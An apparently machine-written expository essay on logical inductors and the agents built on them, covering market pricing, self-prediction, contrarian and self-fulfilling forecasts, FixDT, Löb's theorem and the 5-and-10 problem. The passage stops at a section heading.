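# Agents built on logical inductors: what they learn to believe about their own actions and the actions of others

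## Logical inductors and the agents built on them

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, including sentences about what computer programs will output, and revises those probabilities day by day. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defined the term and proved that such algorithms exist. Its five authors worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley. They had in mind mathematical questions, such as conjectures, long computations and distant digits of pi. But a program that chooses actions is also a mathematical object, so a logical inductor can assign probabilities to what that program will choose. A logical inductor could therefore serve as the predicting part of an agent that has to think about itself.

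MIRI (2016) held a public question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum on October 12, 2016. One reader asked how far logical induction had narrowed the gaps in existing models of good reasoning, especially when a reasoner must predict long computations that include its own source code. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, then a MIRI research associate who co-wrote the logical induction paper, replied as TsviBT (*All of TsviBT's Comments + Replies*). He wrote that researchers could now write down models of agents that use logical inductors to model the world. In some cases, which he did not specify, he said these agents learn "sane beliefs about their own actions", about other agents' actions and about the effects of all these actions.

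"Sane" is a loose word. If it means accurate, the claim breaks up into three tests:

1. *Own action.* Does the agent give a high probability to the action that it will in fact take?
2. *Others' actions.* Does it predict the other agents in its world as well as its resources allow?
3. *Consequences.* Does it know what each available action would bring, including the actions that it does not take?

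Once an action happens, anyone can compare it with what was predicted, and the same is true of the consequences of the action an agent takes. But to choose an action, the agent must compare it with the alternatives, and nothing happens that could confirm or refute its beliefs about the ones it passes up. An agent could therefore be right about everything that occurs and still choose badly.

### Uncertainty about a digit of pi

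Ordinary probability theory deals with ignorance about the world. Someone who does not know how a coin landed can look at it and update. The theory has no room for ignorance about mathematics, which Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate with the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". Hardly anyone knows whether this is true, and no observation of the outside world will help, because the digit follows from the definition of pi. Ten per cent seems a sensible guess for the probability that it is true.

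The laws of probability do not allow that guess. If φ is true, every statement implies it, including "1+1=2", and a sentence must be at least as probable as any sentence that implies it. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, it implies a contradiction, so its probability must be zero.

Researchers call this kind of ignorance logical uncertainty. A deterministic agent can be logically uncertain about its own next action. Even if it has a complete copy of its source code, which together with the input determines the action, it does not know the action until it has done the computation. It can be uncertain in the same way about the actions of an opponent whose code it can read.

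### Sentences as shares

The usual argument for the laws of probability is that a person whose probabilities break them will accept a set of bets, called a "Dutch book", that loses money however things turn out. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't know to construct such a set of bets. Garrabrant and colleagues instead require only that no *efficient* betting strategy can make an *unlimited* amount of money from the reasoner.

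In the definition of a logical inductor, each sentence φ has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. On day n the reasoner publishes a price P_n(φ) for each sentence and has to buy or sell shares at that price. A price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The sequence of prices P_1, P_2, ... is called the market.

A trader is a program that trades against the market. For each day n, it produces a strategy that turns the prices through day n into orders to buy and sell. The trader must be efficient, meaning that it writes down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The size of its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price never flips a large purchase into a large sale.

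The deductive process, a computable list of accepted sentences that grows from day to day, determines what the shares are worth. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. The existence theorem covers any such computable list, so an agent's designer can add observations to it, such as "on day 3 the agent went left and received 10", as long as the environment is computable.

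On any given day most sentences are still open, so a trader's holdings have a separate net worth in each world that is still plausible. A world marks every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not", and it is plausible on day n if it agrees with the list so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

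A trade from *Logical Induction* shows the bookkeeping. On one day the market prices "1+1=2" at 90 cents, "1+1≠2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first sentence, sells three of the second and sells one of the third. It pays

4 × $0.90 − 3 × $0.05 − 1 × $0.98 = $2.47.

Whoever sells a share owes $1 if the sentence is true. Before the deductive process has listed anything relevant, the worst plausible world is one where 1+1≠2 and Goldbach's conjecture are both true. In that world the trader's four purchased shares are worthless and it owes $4, so it is down $6.47. Then the process lists "1+1=2". Now the four shares are worth $4, and the three that the trader sold cost it nothing. The trader is sure to profit, although nobody has settled Goldbach's conjecture. It is up $0.53 if the conjecture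 is true and $1.53 if it is false.

Making a profit once does not count as exploiting a market, so a logical inductor can lose money to a clever trader for a while, but it cannot keep making the same mistake forever. For example, a market that kept "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever would not be a logical inductor. Suppose a trader bought one share a day and the proof appeared on day 10. The trader's net worth would never drop below −$5, and from then on it would rise by 50 cents a day without limit.

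The floor excludes traders that risk unlimited losses. A trader that doubles its stake after every loss comes out ahead in any world where it eventually wins. But for any fixed sum, there are plausible worlds in which it has lost more than that, so its gains do not count against the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Suppose φ and ψ are both unprovable, but at least one must be true. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", these shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. A market can therefore fail the criterion because its prices are inconsistent with each other, as well as because they turn out wrong.

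### How the algorithm finds prices

The construction begins with a single trader. Given the trader's strategy for the day, the algorithm looks for prices at which the trader makes no trades. The strategy must be continuous in the prices, so if the trader buys φ at 30 cents and sells it at 70 cents, it does neither at some price in between. (A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would leave no such price, which is why the definition excludes it.) If the trader would buy at every price, the algorithm can set the price at $1, where the purchase cannot make a profit. A fixed-point theorem gives the same result for many sentences at once, and the algorithm searches through rational prices until it finds some that come close enough.

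The next step is to list all the efficient traders and merge them into one "supertrader", which includes more of them each day. The algorithm then sets each day's prices to keep the supertrader's winnings from growing without limit. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the supertrader's winnings would grow without limit too, so no trader on the list can exploit it.

The losses of bad traders could cancel the winnings of a good one, so each trader gets a limited stake. The list of traders is infinite, but their stakes must add up to a finite sum, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do. Traders early in the list then have much more influence on early prices than traders far down it.

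A toy market with two traders makes the effect visible. Let each trader's demand for φ be its wealth times the gap between its own estimate and the price. The first has wealth 0.50 and estimates φ at 90%, and the second has wealth 0.25 and estimates it at 30%. Demand and supply balance where

0.50 × (0.9 − p) + 0.25 × (0.3 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.70, the average of the two estimates weighted by wealth. At this price the first trader buys a tenth of a share from the second. If φ turns out false, 7 cents change hands, and the two traders now hold 0.43 and 0.32. For the next sentence about which they disagree in the same way, the price is about 0.64. The richer trader still dominates, but less than before, and if it keeps losing, its influence will fade.

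Starting wealth therefore acts roughly like a prior in Bayesian statistics. Its influence fades in the long run wherever the deductive process settles the bets, but it can matter a lot in the short run. For an agent, the short run has lasting effects because early prices determine which actions it tries first, and those actions determine what it observes. It is also hard to see from outside how a given day's prices came about. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the first paper, that the mechanism behind the updates "is not very transparent".

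### What the criterion guarantees

Most proofs about logical inductors assume that the prices lack some good property, describe an efficient trader that would profit from this forever, and conclude by contradiction that the property holds.

In the simplest case, *convergence*, the price of every sentence approaches a limit. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy low, sell high and make 20 cents each time. The trader would only need to react to the swings, not predict them. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability, with theorems at 1 and refutable sentences at 0.

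A logical inductor can learn to price theorems accurately before they are proved, which matters more to an agent that has to act today than how prices behave in the limit. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on be theorems that a program can write down quickly but that take ever longer to prove. Then P_n(φ_n), the price of the nth theorem on day n, approaches 1 as n grows, however late each proof arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction. Their example is a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all inputs at once. The market learns to price "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" near 1 long before anyone could have run the program on that input. It also learns to make the prices of the three separate outputs add up to 1. These outputs are mutually exclusive, as are an agent's options on a given day.

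*Calibration* concerns the sentences in between. Among all the sentences that the market prices near 80% on their respective days, if the share of true ones settles to a limit, that limit is 80%. But the share may never settle. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and a different unpredictable digit of pi determines whether each block is entirely true or entirely false. A good reasoner prices each sentence at 50%, but its record looks badly calibrated at the end of almost any block, because the latest block outweighs all the earlier ones. An agent that meets the same opponent in ever longer stretches could have a similar problem.

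Some sequences of sentences have no pattern that an efficient method can find. A sequence is *pseudorandom with frequency p* if the sentences selected by any efficiently computable rule, even one that uses market prices, are true with frequency p in the long run. For such a sequence, P_n(φ_n) approaches p. If very distant digits of pi are that hard to predict, the market price of "this digit is a 7" settles at 10% and stays there until the digit has been computed. The theorem matters for problems that involve a coin flip, since a hard-to-compute digit can serve as the coin, and for opponents whose choices the inductor cannot work out.

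This all looks promising for the first two tests, because the actions of the agent and of others are outputs of computations, and these markets learn to predict such outputs. There are two reservations, however.

The guarantees are asymptotic, meaning that they hold from some day on, and the theorems put no bound on how late that day may be. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can take a logical inductor, set every price on day 23 to zero, and still have a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days doesn't affect whether the criterion is met. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing for an agent that makes one important decision on day 23. The results describe what eventually happens to agents that face a problem repeatedly.

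Garrabrant and colleagues also state that their algorithm "is not a decision-making algorithm". They mean that it does not select what to reason about, so it cannot focus its computing time on the sentences that matter for a choice. A logical inductor also does not choose actions. It outputs prices, and somebody has to add a rule that turns those prices into actions.

### From prices to actions

The agent faces one decision each day. On day n, its program outputs an action A_n and the agent receives a utility U_n, a number that measures how good the result is. Both are outputs of computations, so the market has prices for sentences such as "A_n = right" and "U_n = 10".

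To compare actions the agent needs conditional probabilities, which it gets from the usual ratio:

P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ).

In market terms this ratio is the price of a *conditional contract*, a bet on φ that is void if ψ turns out false. A trader can build one out of ordinary shares. Suppose "A_n = right" costs 20 cents and "A_n = right and U_n = 10" costs 15 cents, so that the ratio is 0.75. To bet on "U_n = 10" at 75 cents, conditional on the agent going right, the trader buys one share of the joint sentence for 15 cents and sells 0.75 shares of "A_n = right", also for 15 cents. If the agent goes left, both kinds of share are worth nothing and the trader breaks even. If the agent goes right, the trader gains $1.00 − $0.75 = $0.25 if the agent receives 10 and loses $0.75 otherwise.

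Expected utility is the average of the possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. With conditional probabilities as the weights it becomes the conditional expectation

E_n(U_n | A_n = a) = sum over all possible values u of u × P_n(U_n = u | A_n = a).

The simplest agent built on a logical inductor computes this number for every available action and takes the action with the highest number, using a fixed rule to break ties. It is called LIEDT, for "logical inductor evidential decision theory", though some authors write LIDT.

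In the same example, the utility is either 10 or 0, and going right has a conditional expectation of 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. If "A_n = left" costs 80 cents and "A_n = left and U_n = 10" costs 40 cents, going left has a conditional expectation of 0.5 × 10 = 5. The agent therefore goes right, although its own market gave that action a probability of only 20%, and so it fails the test of its own action on that day. If this happened every day, a trader could apply the agent's rule to the published prices, work out which way the agent will go, and buy shares of that action while they are cheap. Such trades would tend to correct the inductor's beliefs about the agent, but every correction also changes prices on which the agent's choice depends.

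The market corrects beliefs about the consequences of actions much less reliably. When the agent goes right, the deductive process lists the result, and traders that bet wrongly on the result of going right lose money. Contracts conditional on going left are void, so no trader gains or loses money on them. A wrong conditional price can therefore persist for as long as the agent avoids the action, and the wrong price may be why the agent avoids it. To learn the results of each action, many of the proposed agents use exploration, which means taking each action at some small minimum rate, whatever its expected utility.

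As the agent becomes more predictable, the conditional probabilities for actions it is unlikely to take become even more sensitive to small price changes. If the market prices "A_n = left" at a tenth of a cent, a shift of a twentieth of a cent in the price of "A_n = left and U_n = 10" moves the conditional probability by 50 percentage points. If the price of "A_n = left" is exactly zero, the conditional probability is undefined, and any number used in its place is a convention. So learning to predict the agent's own action can make the market's estimates of the consequences of unlikely actions less reliable.

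Two theorems about logical inductors give little help with actions that a deterministic agent does not take. The first is that a logical inductor never drives the price of a sentence to zero in the limit unless the sentence is refutable. But "A_n = left" is refutable on every day when the agent goes right, because running the program refutes it. The second is that the prices conditional on a sentence ψ themselves form a logical inductor for a deductive process that has ψ as an additional axiom. This is reassuring when ψ may be true. When ψ describes an action that the agent provably does not take, however, adding it makes the axioms inconsistent, and predicting what inconsistent axioms prove is not useful.

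Philosophers call these questions counterpossible because they ask what would follow from something impossible. Mathematicians can answer some of them easily. For example, they say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of a kind they have proved not to exist, even though formal logic allows any conclusion from an impossible premise. Garrabrant and colleagues list reasonable answers to such questions among the things they want from a reasoner, and point to deterministic agents that compare their own possible outputs. They call the question of whether logical inductors give such answers "interesting but unclear".

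### Evidential and causal decision theory

The letters EDT in LIEDT stand for evidential decision theory. It tells an agent to choose the action that would be the best news, that is, the one with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent's taking it. Its main rival, causal decision theory, counts only what the action brings about. It holds fixed everything outside the agent's influence and computes

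sum over all states k of P(k) × (utility of action a in state k),

where the states k describe how things stand independently of the choice, and learning one's own action does not change their probabilities.

Evidential and causal decision theory can recommend different actions when an action is a symptom of something it does not cause. Suppose half of all people carry a gene that always leads to a disease, which has no other cause and reduces utility by 100 units. The gene also makes people more likely to take up a harmless habit that adds 5 units. Among carriers, 80% take up the habit, compared with 20% of non-carriers, so the gene is present in 80% of people with the habit and 20% of those without it. Under evidential decision theory, the habit's expected utility is 5 − 80 = −75 and that of abstaining is −20, so the theory recommends abstaining. Under causal decision theory, the chance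 of having the gene is 50% either way, because the habit does not affect it. The habit's expected utility is then 5 − 50 = −45 and that of abstaining is −50, so the theory recommends the habit.

Most people side with the causal answer here. Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that a person who is deliberating already knows whether she feels the craving, and that once she takes it into account, her choice gives no further evidence about the gene. A similar reply could apply to LIEDT, whose market has usually learned a good deal about the agent's habits before the agent chooses, but it may not cover every case. LIEDT does not represent causes, so if its market has learned a correlation between an action and a bad result, the agent will act on that correlation whatever its source. One variant, LICDT, is meant to remove such correlations by conditioning on the agent taking the action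 while exploring.

The dispute also makes the test of consequences less clear-cut than it looked. The figure of −75 accurately describes people who have the habit, but it is misleading as an estimate of what the habit would do to a particular person. Evidential and causal theorists disagree partly about which of these an agent should estimate accurately.

### Löb's theorem

The deductive process feeds theorems into the market, and some of these theorems may be about the agent itself. What a formal system can prove about its own proofs therefore matters in practice for the agent. The logician Martin Löb published the central result on this in 1955.

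Write □φ for the sentence "Peano arithmetic proves φ". It would be natural for Peano arithmetic to endorse its own proofs, that is, to prove □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true") for every φ. Löb's theorem rules this out unless the system is inconsistent:

If Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only if it can prove φ. If φ is a contradiction, this gives Gödel's result that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

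The proof uses a standard construction to get a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ", or ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). If ψ is provable, then so is □ψ → φ. Peano arithmetic can also check the proof of ψ, so □ψ is provable too, and φ follows from these two. This reasoning can be carried out within Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves □ψ → □φ. If it also proves □φ → φ, then it proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. It therefore proves ψ, and so also □ψ. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, it proves φ.

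The theorem has an odd consequence for agents. Suppose an agent searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic of "this agent goes left" and goes left if it finds one. Its code guarantees that if the sentence is provable, it is true, and Peano arithmetic can prove this. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic then proves that the agent goes left, so the agent finds the proof and goes left. It does so without evaluating whether going left is a good choice, and if its code had named right instead, the same argument would show that it goes right.

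An agent that acts on prices does not run such a search, and logical inductors rely on a weaker trust in their own future probabilities, which Löb's argument does not rule out. But the deductive process still supplies the theorems. If a sequence of theorems is easy to write down, provability induction brings their prices close to 1 before the proofs are complete. This includes any theorems that hold only because of how the agent responds to proofs.

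## Predicting one's own action

Unlike a forecast of a distant digit of pi, a forecast of an agent's action can affect the outcome if the agent reads the forecast before acting. For example, an agent might look up P_n(left), the price of "A_n = left" on day n, and go left exactly when this price is below 0.5, which makes it do the opposite of what the market predicts.

Every forecast of this contrarian agent's action seems bound to fail. The agent goes left if the price of "left" is below 0.5, and right otherwise. At a price of 0.2 it goes left, and the forecast is off by 0.8. At 0.9 it goes right, and the forecast is off by 0.9. At exactly 0.5 it goes right, and the error of 0.5 is the smallest any forecaster could achieve. So the agent can never give a high probability to the action it is about to take, however good its market is.

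The case resembles the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), with a price in place of truth. A program outputs the market prices, so ordinary arithmetic can describe them. Garrabrant and colleagues need no special symbol for belief, because the recursion theorem, a standard result about programs, lets a sentence refer to its own price. Running the agent is not circular, because it computes the price first, then compares it with 0.5 and moves.

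### Prices of sentences about prices

How well does a logical inductor know its own prices? The introspection theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues concerns a sequence of sentences φ_n that a program can write down quickly, and bounds a_n and b_n, which may themselves depend on the prices. Choose any efficiently computable margins δ_n that shrink towards zero. Then there are errors ε_n, also shrinking towards zero, such that on every day n:

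- if P_n(φ_n) lies between a_n + δ_n and b_n − δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") > 1 − ε_n;
- if P_n(φ_n) lies below a_n − δ_n or above b_n + δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") < ε_n.

Suppose the bounds are 0.4 and 0.6 and the day's margin is 0.01. If the price of φ_n is 0.50, the market assigns probability near 1 to the statement that the price is between the bounds. If the price is 0.70, it assigns that statement probability near 0. At 0.597 the theorem gives no guarantee, because the price is within 0.01 of the upper bound.

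The proof derives this from a more general form of provability induction. Intuitively, it holds because a trader can buy the sentence "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n" whenever the price of φ_n is safely inside the bounds. The sentence is then true, so the trader can't lose, and it would exploit any market that kept the sentence's price low. The margin is needed because orders must change continuously with prices. The trader has to reduce its order to zero as the price of φ_n nears a bound, so it can't exploit mispricing very close to the bound.

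This margin also keeps the contrarian agent from causing a contradiction. For a fixed number p between 0 and 1, let χ_n be a sentence that is true exactly when P_n(χ_n) < p. By the paradox-resistance theorem, P_n(χ_n) approaches p as n grows.

To see why, suppose that the price repeatedly fell to p − ε or lower, for some fixed ε > 0. On each such day χ_n is true, because its price is below p, so a trader that buys a share pays at most p − ε and eventually collects $1. Now suppose that the price repeatedly rose to p + ε or higher. On those days χ_n is false, so a trader that sells a share keeps at least p + ε. Either trader can limit its risk by letting old bets settle before it places new ones, so either would exploit the market. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so the price must converge to p.

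Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely you think it is that, at 10am tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Confidence that the claim is true is a reason to doubt it, and confidence that it is false is a reason to believe it. Your probability therefore ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side the scanner will find it on.

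### What the contrarian agent does

The price of "left" therefore approaches 0.5 for the agent with the threshold 0.5. The agent still takes a definite action each day, depending on whether the exact price is above or below 0.5, and the difference may appear only in the twentieth decimal place.

The price can't stay on one side of the 0.5 threshold. Suppose one trader uses the agent's rule and orders (0.5 − x)/0.01 shares of "left" at a price x near 0.5, where a negative number means a sale. A second trader always orders 0.2 shares. Their orders cancel at x = 0.502, so the agent goes right and the second trader loses about 10 cents. If the price stayed slightly above 0.5 every day, the agent would always go right. A third trader that relied only on this pattern could then sell a share of "left" each day for about 50 cents and keep the money. But its sales would push the price below 0.5, and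 the agent would go left.

So the agent's actions must look irregular to every efficient trader. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the share of true sentences χ_n has p as a limit point, meaning that it keeps returning arbitrarily close to p, though it may move away in between. For the contrarian agent, the share of days on which it goes left keeps returning close to one half. Each forecast misses by about 0.5, but the forecasts are calibrated in the sense that no efficient betting rule can find a lasting bias in them. Anyone who computes the day's price to enough decimals knows the action, but by then the price is already fixed.

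With a threshold of 0.8, the price approaches 80 cents and the agent goes left on roughly four days out of five. The average forecast error is about 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A market that stayed at 79.9 cents would be more accurate, since the agent would go left every day and each forecast would be off by only 0.201. But a trader could buy "left" at 79.9 cents every day and collect a dollar each time, so no logical inductor can keep that price. When forecasts affect the outcome, prices that nobody can exploit may not be the most accurate ones.

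A market may be unable to settle on a prediction of an agent's action even when the agent isn't programmed to defy predictions. Suppose LIEDT, which takes the action with the highest conditional expectation, meets a bystander who reads the market and pays 10 for whichever action, left or right, had the lower price. If the price of "left" is clearly below 50 cents, the market learns this by introspection, and the conditional expectation is nearly 10 for going left and near 0 for going right, so LIEDT goes left. By the same reasoning, it goes right when the price of "left" is clearly above 50 cents. The price therefore cannot stay clearly above or below 50 cents. Designers can also deliberately use self-referential sentences to make an agent explore unpredictably.

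### Forecasts that make themselves true

Under the reverse rule, the agent goes left when P_n(left) is 0.5 or more and right otherwise. If the market assigns probability 1 to either action, the agent takes that action. Either forecast would therefore be perfectly accurate, and no trader could profit from it.

The construction of the logical inductor shows where this freedom comes from. To find a price at which a trader cannot profit, the existence proof uses the map

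new price = old price + number of shares ordered at the old price,

with any result above 1 cut to 1 and any result below 0 raised to 0. A price that this map leaves unchanged will do. A trader that understands the contrarian agent might order 0.5 − x shares at price x, and the only unchanged price is then 0.5. For the reversed rule it might order x − 0.5 shares. Then 0, 0.5 and 1 are all unchanged prices. At a price of $1 the trader still buys, and at zero it still sells, but neither trade can make a profit. The algorithm takes whichever suitable price its search finds first.

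The price of 0.5 is unstable because any visible move away from it is self-fulfilling. If the price rises to 0.6, the agent goes left, and traders who bet on "left" make money. With the contrarian agent, those traders would have lost money and the price would have fallen back.

The traders' initial wealth can decide between the two stable forecasts. Use the toy market from before, where each trader's demand is its wealth times the gap between its own estimate and the price. One trader estimates "left" at 90% and has wealth 0.50, and the other estimates it at 10% and has wealth 0.25. The price is

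(0.50 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) / 0.75 = 0.63,

so the agent goes left. The richer trader wins about 5 cents, and the next price is about 0.69. If the two traders swap their starting wealth, the first price is 0.37, the agent goes right, and the next price is about 0.31. In each market the early favourite keeps winning.

The logical induction criterion does not favour either history, so two logical inductors can settle on opposite forecasts for the same agent and both be right about what it does. Suppose the reward is 10 for going left and 0 for going right. The agent whose richer trader expected "right" then gets no reward on any day, even though its forecasts of its own action are as good as forecasts can be.

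An agent can make every forecast of its own action self-confirming by going left with exactly the probability that the market gives, using hard-to-compute digits as its source of randomness. It then goes left on 30% of days if that probability is 0.3, and on 70% if it is 0.7.

*On decision-prediction fixed points*, an online discussion, gives an everyday example of agents whose choices and beliefs support each other. People who think they are competent may work at improving and become competent, while people who think they are incompetent may not try. Either belief can turn out true, so the outcome does not show which one the person should have started with.

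### Choosing the forecast

If several forecasts would come true, an agent might pick the one with the best results. Abram Demski develops this idea in *FixDT*, an essay on fixed-point decision theory, and credits the name and many of the ideas to Scott Garrabrant.

The agent starts with a function b rather than with a single set of probabilities. If the agent came to hold the probabilities q, then b(q) would be the probabilities of what actually happens. The agent has to settle on some q that satisfies two constraints:

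- *Epistemic:* b(q) = q, so that holding these probabilities does not refute them.
- *Instrumental:* among all such q, choose the one with the highest expected utility.

If b is continuous, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one suitable q exists. The contrarian rule jumps at 0.5, so the agent has to approximate it with a steep slope. For example, b(x) could be 1 up to x = 0.49, then fall in a straight line to 0 at x = 0.51 and stay there. The only solution is then 0.5. If the rule is reversed, the slope runs upwards and the solutions are 0, 0.5 and 1. If going left is worth 10 and going right is worth nothing, these solutions have expected utilities of 0, 5 and 10, so the agent adopts the belief that it will go left, and then does.

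LIEDT takes the market's prices as given and then selects an action, whereas an agent of Demski's kind makes its decision by selecting the prices. Its motor responds to its belief about what the motor will do. The designer no longer has to list the available actions, because an action is any part of the world that does what the agent expects it to do.

But the agent must learn which parts of the world those are, and Demski is pessimistic about this in *FixDT*, although he only sketches an argument and doesn't prove that it's impossible. The agent never observes the function b, only what happens after it has chosen one set of probabilities.

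Suppose the agent mixes two hypotheses about the reversed rule, weighted by how much it trusts them. One is the true rule, and the other is b(x) = x/2, which drags every forecast halfway towards "right". Give the false hypothesis 80% of the weight. The mixture then turns a forecast of 1 into

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6,

so a firm belief in going left no longer counts as self-confirming. The only forecast that the mixture leaves unchanged is 0. The agent adopts it and goes right, as both hypotheses predicted. Since they agree at the one forecast that the agent ever makes, the false hypothesis never loses any weight. Demski compares this to a market that selects actions by conditional bets, where a rich bettor can predict disaster from an action, prevent it from being chosen, and get the money back.

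Some solutions are easier to learn than others. Under the reversed rule, an agent always goes left when the forecast is 0.9, so hypotheses that raise the forecast toward 1 gain credit. Demski calls a solution attractive when nearby forecasts are pushed toward it in this way. The forecast of 0.5 is repulsive, because a slightly higher or lower forecast produces an outcome even further from 0.5. He suggests that an agent may be able to learn the attractive solutions, but these can be terrible and the repulsive ones excellent.

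*FixDT* gives the example of a news network that honestly forecasts bank runs. Its reports frighten depositors, so about 5% more runs occur than it forecasts. A forecast of 100 is followed by 105 runs, a corrected forecast of 105 by about 110, and so on. The network could report 10% fewer than it expects, but viewers might notice and add the 10% back. Its reports would also no longer be honest probabilities.

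Another remedy is to build motors that shift the agent's forecasts towards good outcomes before carrying them out, so that only good actions would confirm the forecasts. Demski objects that such a motor would need information about which outcomes are good, so it might as well make the decision itself. The remedy moves the decision from the agent's beliefs back to a separate rule, as in LIEDT.

### Trusting later beliefs

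An agent that plans ahead also needs a view of its own future beliefs. Let P_n(φ_n) be the probability that a logical inductor assigns to the sentence φ_n on day n, and let f(n) be a day after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, as n grows, P_n(φ_n) approaches the inductor's expectation on day n of P_f(n)(φ_n). In the long run, a logical inductor that expects to be 90% sure tomorrow that it will go left is therefore already about 90% sure today.

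The self-trust theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is stronger. Roughly, for any probability p,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

Suppose the market prices φ at 30% today and assigns a 20% probability to later pricing φ above 95%. It must then assign at least 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% to the case where the later price is above 95% and φ is true. That leaves at most 11 of the 30 percentage points for the case where φ is true but the later price is 95% or lower.

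The exact theorem replaces "P_later(φ) > p" with a quantity that rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the later price passes p. Without this change the theorem would be false. Let φ be the sentence "the later price of φ is below 0.5". Conditional on the later price being exactly 0.5, φ is false and the inductor gives it a very low probability, but conditional on the price being extremely close to 0.5, the inductor gives φ a probability of about 0.5. The inductor can therefore trust its later beliefs in general and still expect to do better than them on paradoxical sentences such as φ.

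By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot have the corresponding trust in its own proofs. When φ is a contradiction, the self-referential sentence ψ from Löb's proof amounts to "ψ is not provable". The market's counterpart is "the price of this sentence is not above p", which is essentially the contrarian agent's sentence. Trust in its own proofs would lead the formal system to prove ψ and then a contradiction, whereas the price of the market's sentence only converges to p.

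Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They add that he did not turn this into a positive result about tiling, an agent's willingness to keep its own decision procedure in its successors. Self-trust alone is not enough for such a result. A logical inductor trusts that its later probabilities will be accurate, but accurate probabilities imply little about whether an agent will choose well. The agent that goes right for nothing every day, for example, accurately expects to do so.

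### Deliberation and prediction

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person who is still deciding can assign probabilities to her own options. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that she can. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction.

One argument for their view starts from the idea that a probability is a betting rate. Suppose going left is worth 1 to an agent and going right is worth 0. She gains by buying a ticket that pays 10 if she goes right, and then going right, as long as the ticket costs less than 9. She would also pay up to 10 for a ticket that pays 10 if she goes left. Her betting rates are then 0.9 and 1.0, which add up to 1.9 rather than 1, so they can't be probabilities. They reflect what the bets would lead her to do, not what she expected to do before they were offered.

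Levi also based an argument on the agent's rationality. If an agent is certain she will choose the best option and can work out which one it is, she must give the others probability zero. She then no longer regards them as things she might do, so she has nothing left to decide.

James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek defend assigning probabilities to one's own acts. They hold that the betting argument shows only that bets are a poor way to measure these probabilities, because offering a bet can change them. Someone deciding whether to have another drink may know from experience how likely she is to have it. Joyce adds that an agent who regards herself as free need not base such a belief on past evidence, since holding the belief can help make it true.

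The theorems about logical inductors show that an agent can assign probabilities to its own acts without contradiction, even when the act depends on those probabilities and the agent is built to defy them. Levi's second argument also requires an agent that can immediately work out which option is best, but a logical inductor must set its prices before anyone has finished that computation.

The betting argument still partly holds despite these theorems. The traders do not choose the action, so they have no direct way to win their own bets. But under the reversed rule, the trader with two thirds of the wealth did make its forecast come true by betting on it. The theorems also do not show that a market price is the deliberating agent's own degree of belief. Spohn could reply that the market is an observer inside the agent, and that the deliberating part is the rule that picks the action.

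Self-prediction may also help an agent to choose. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger studies models in which deliberation unfolds over time. Other philosophers had used such models to argue against the introspective defence of evidential decision theory, as in the reply about the craving and the gene. Huttegger argues that the defence works on an adequate account of deliberation, though he calls his proposal modest. A logical inductor has some of the self-knowledge that this defence requires, because LIEDT computes its conditional expectations from prices, and the inductor learns its own prices. In a near tie, however, the choice depends on differences too small for the introspection theorem to cover.

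LIEDT needs probabilities for its own acts to compute its conditional expectations, so it cannot follow Spohn's advice to do without them. Levi's worry about options with probability zero therefore becomes a practical problem when LIEDT faces the same choice day after day and its market learns what it will do.

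## Five or ten dollars: an option the agent never takes

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. No other agent is involved, and the payoff doesn't depend on a forecast of its choice. It should obviously take the ten. Yet researchers have described agents that follow sensible-looking rules, make no logical mistakes, and take the five. This is called the 5-and-10 problem, and it first came up for agents that act on proofs rather than probabilities.

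### A proof that makes itself true

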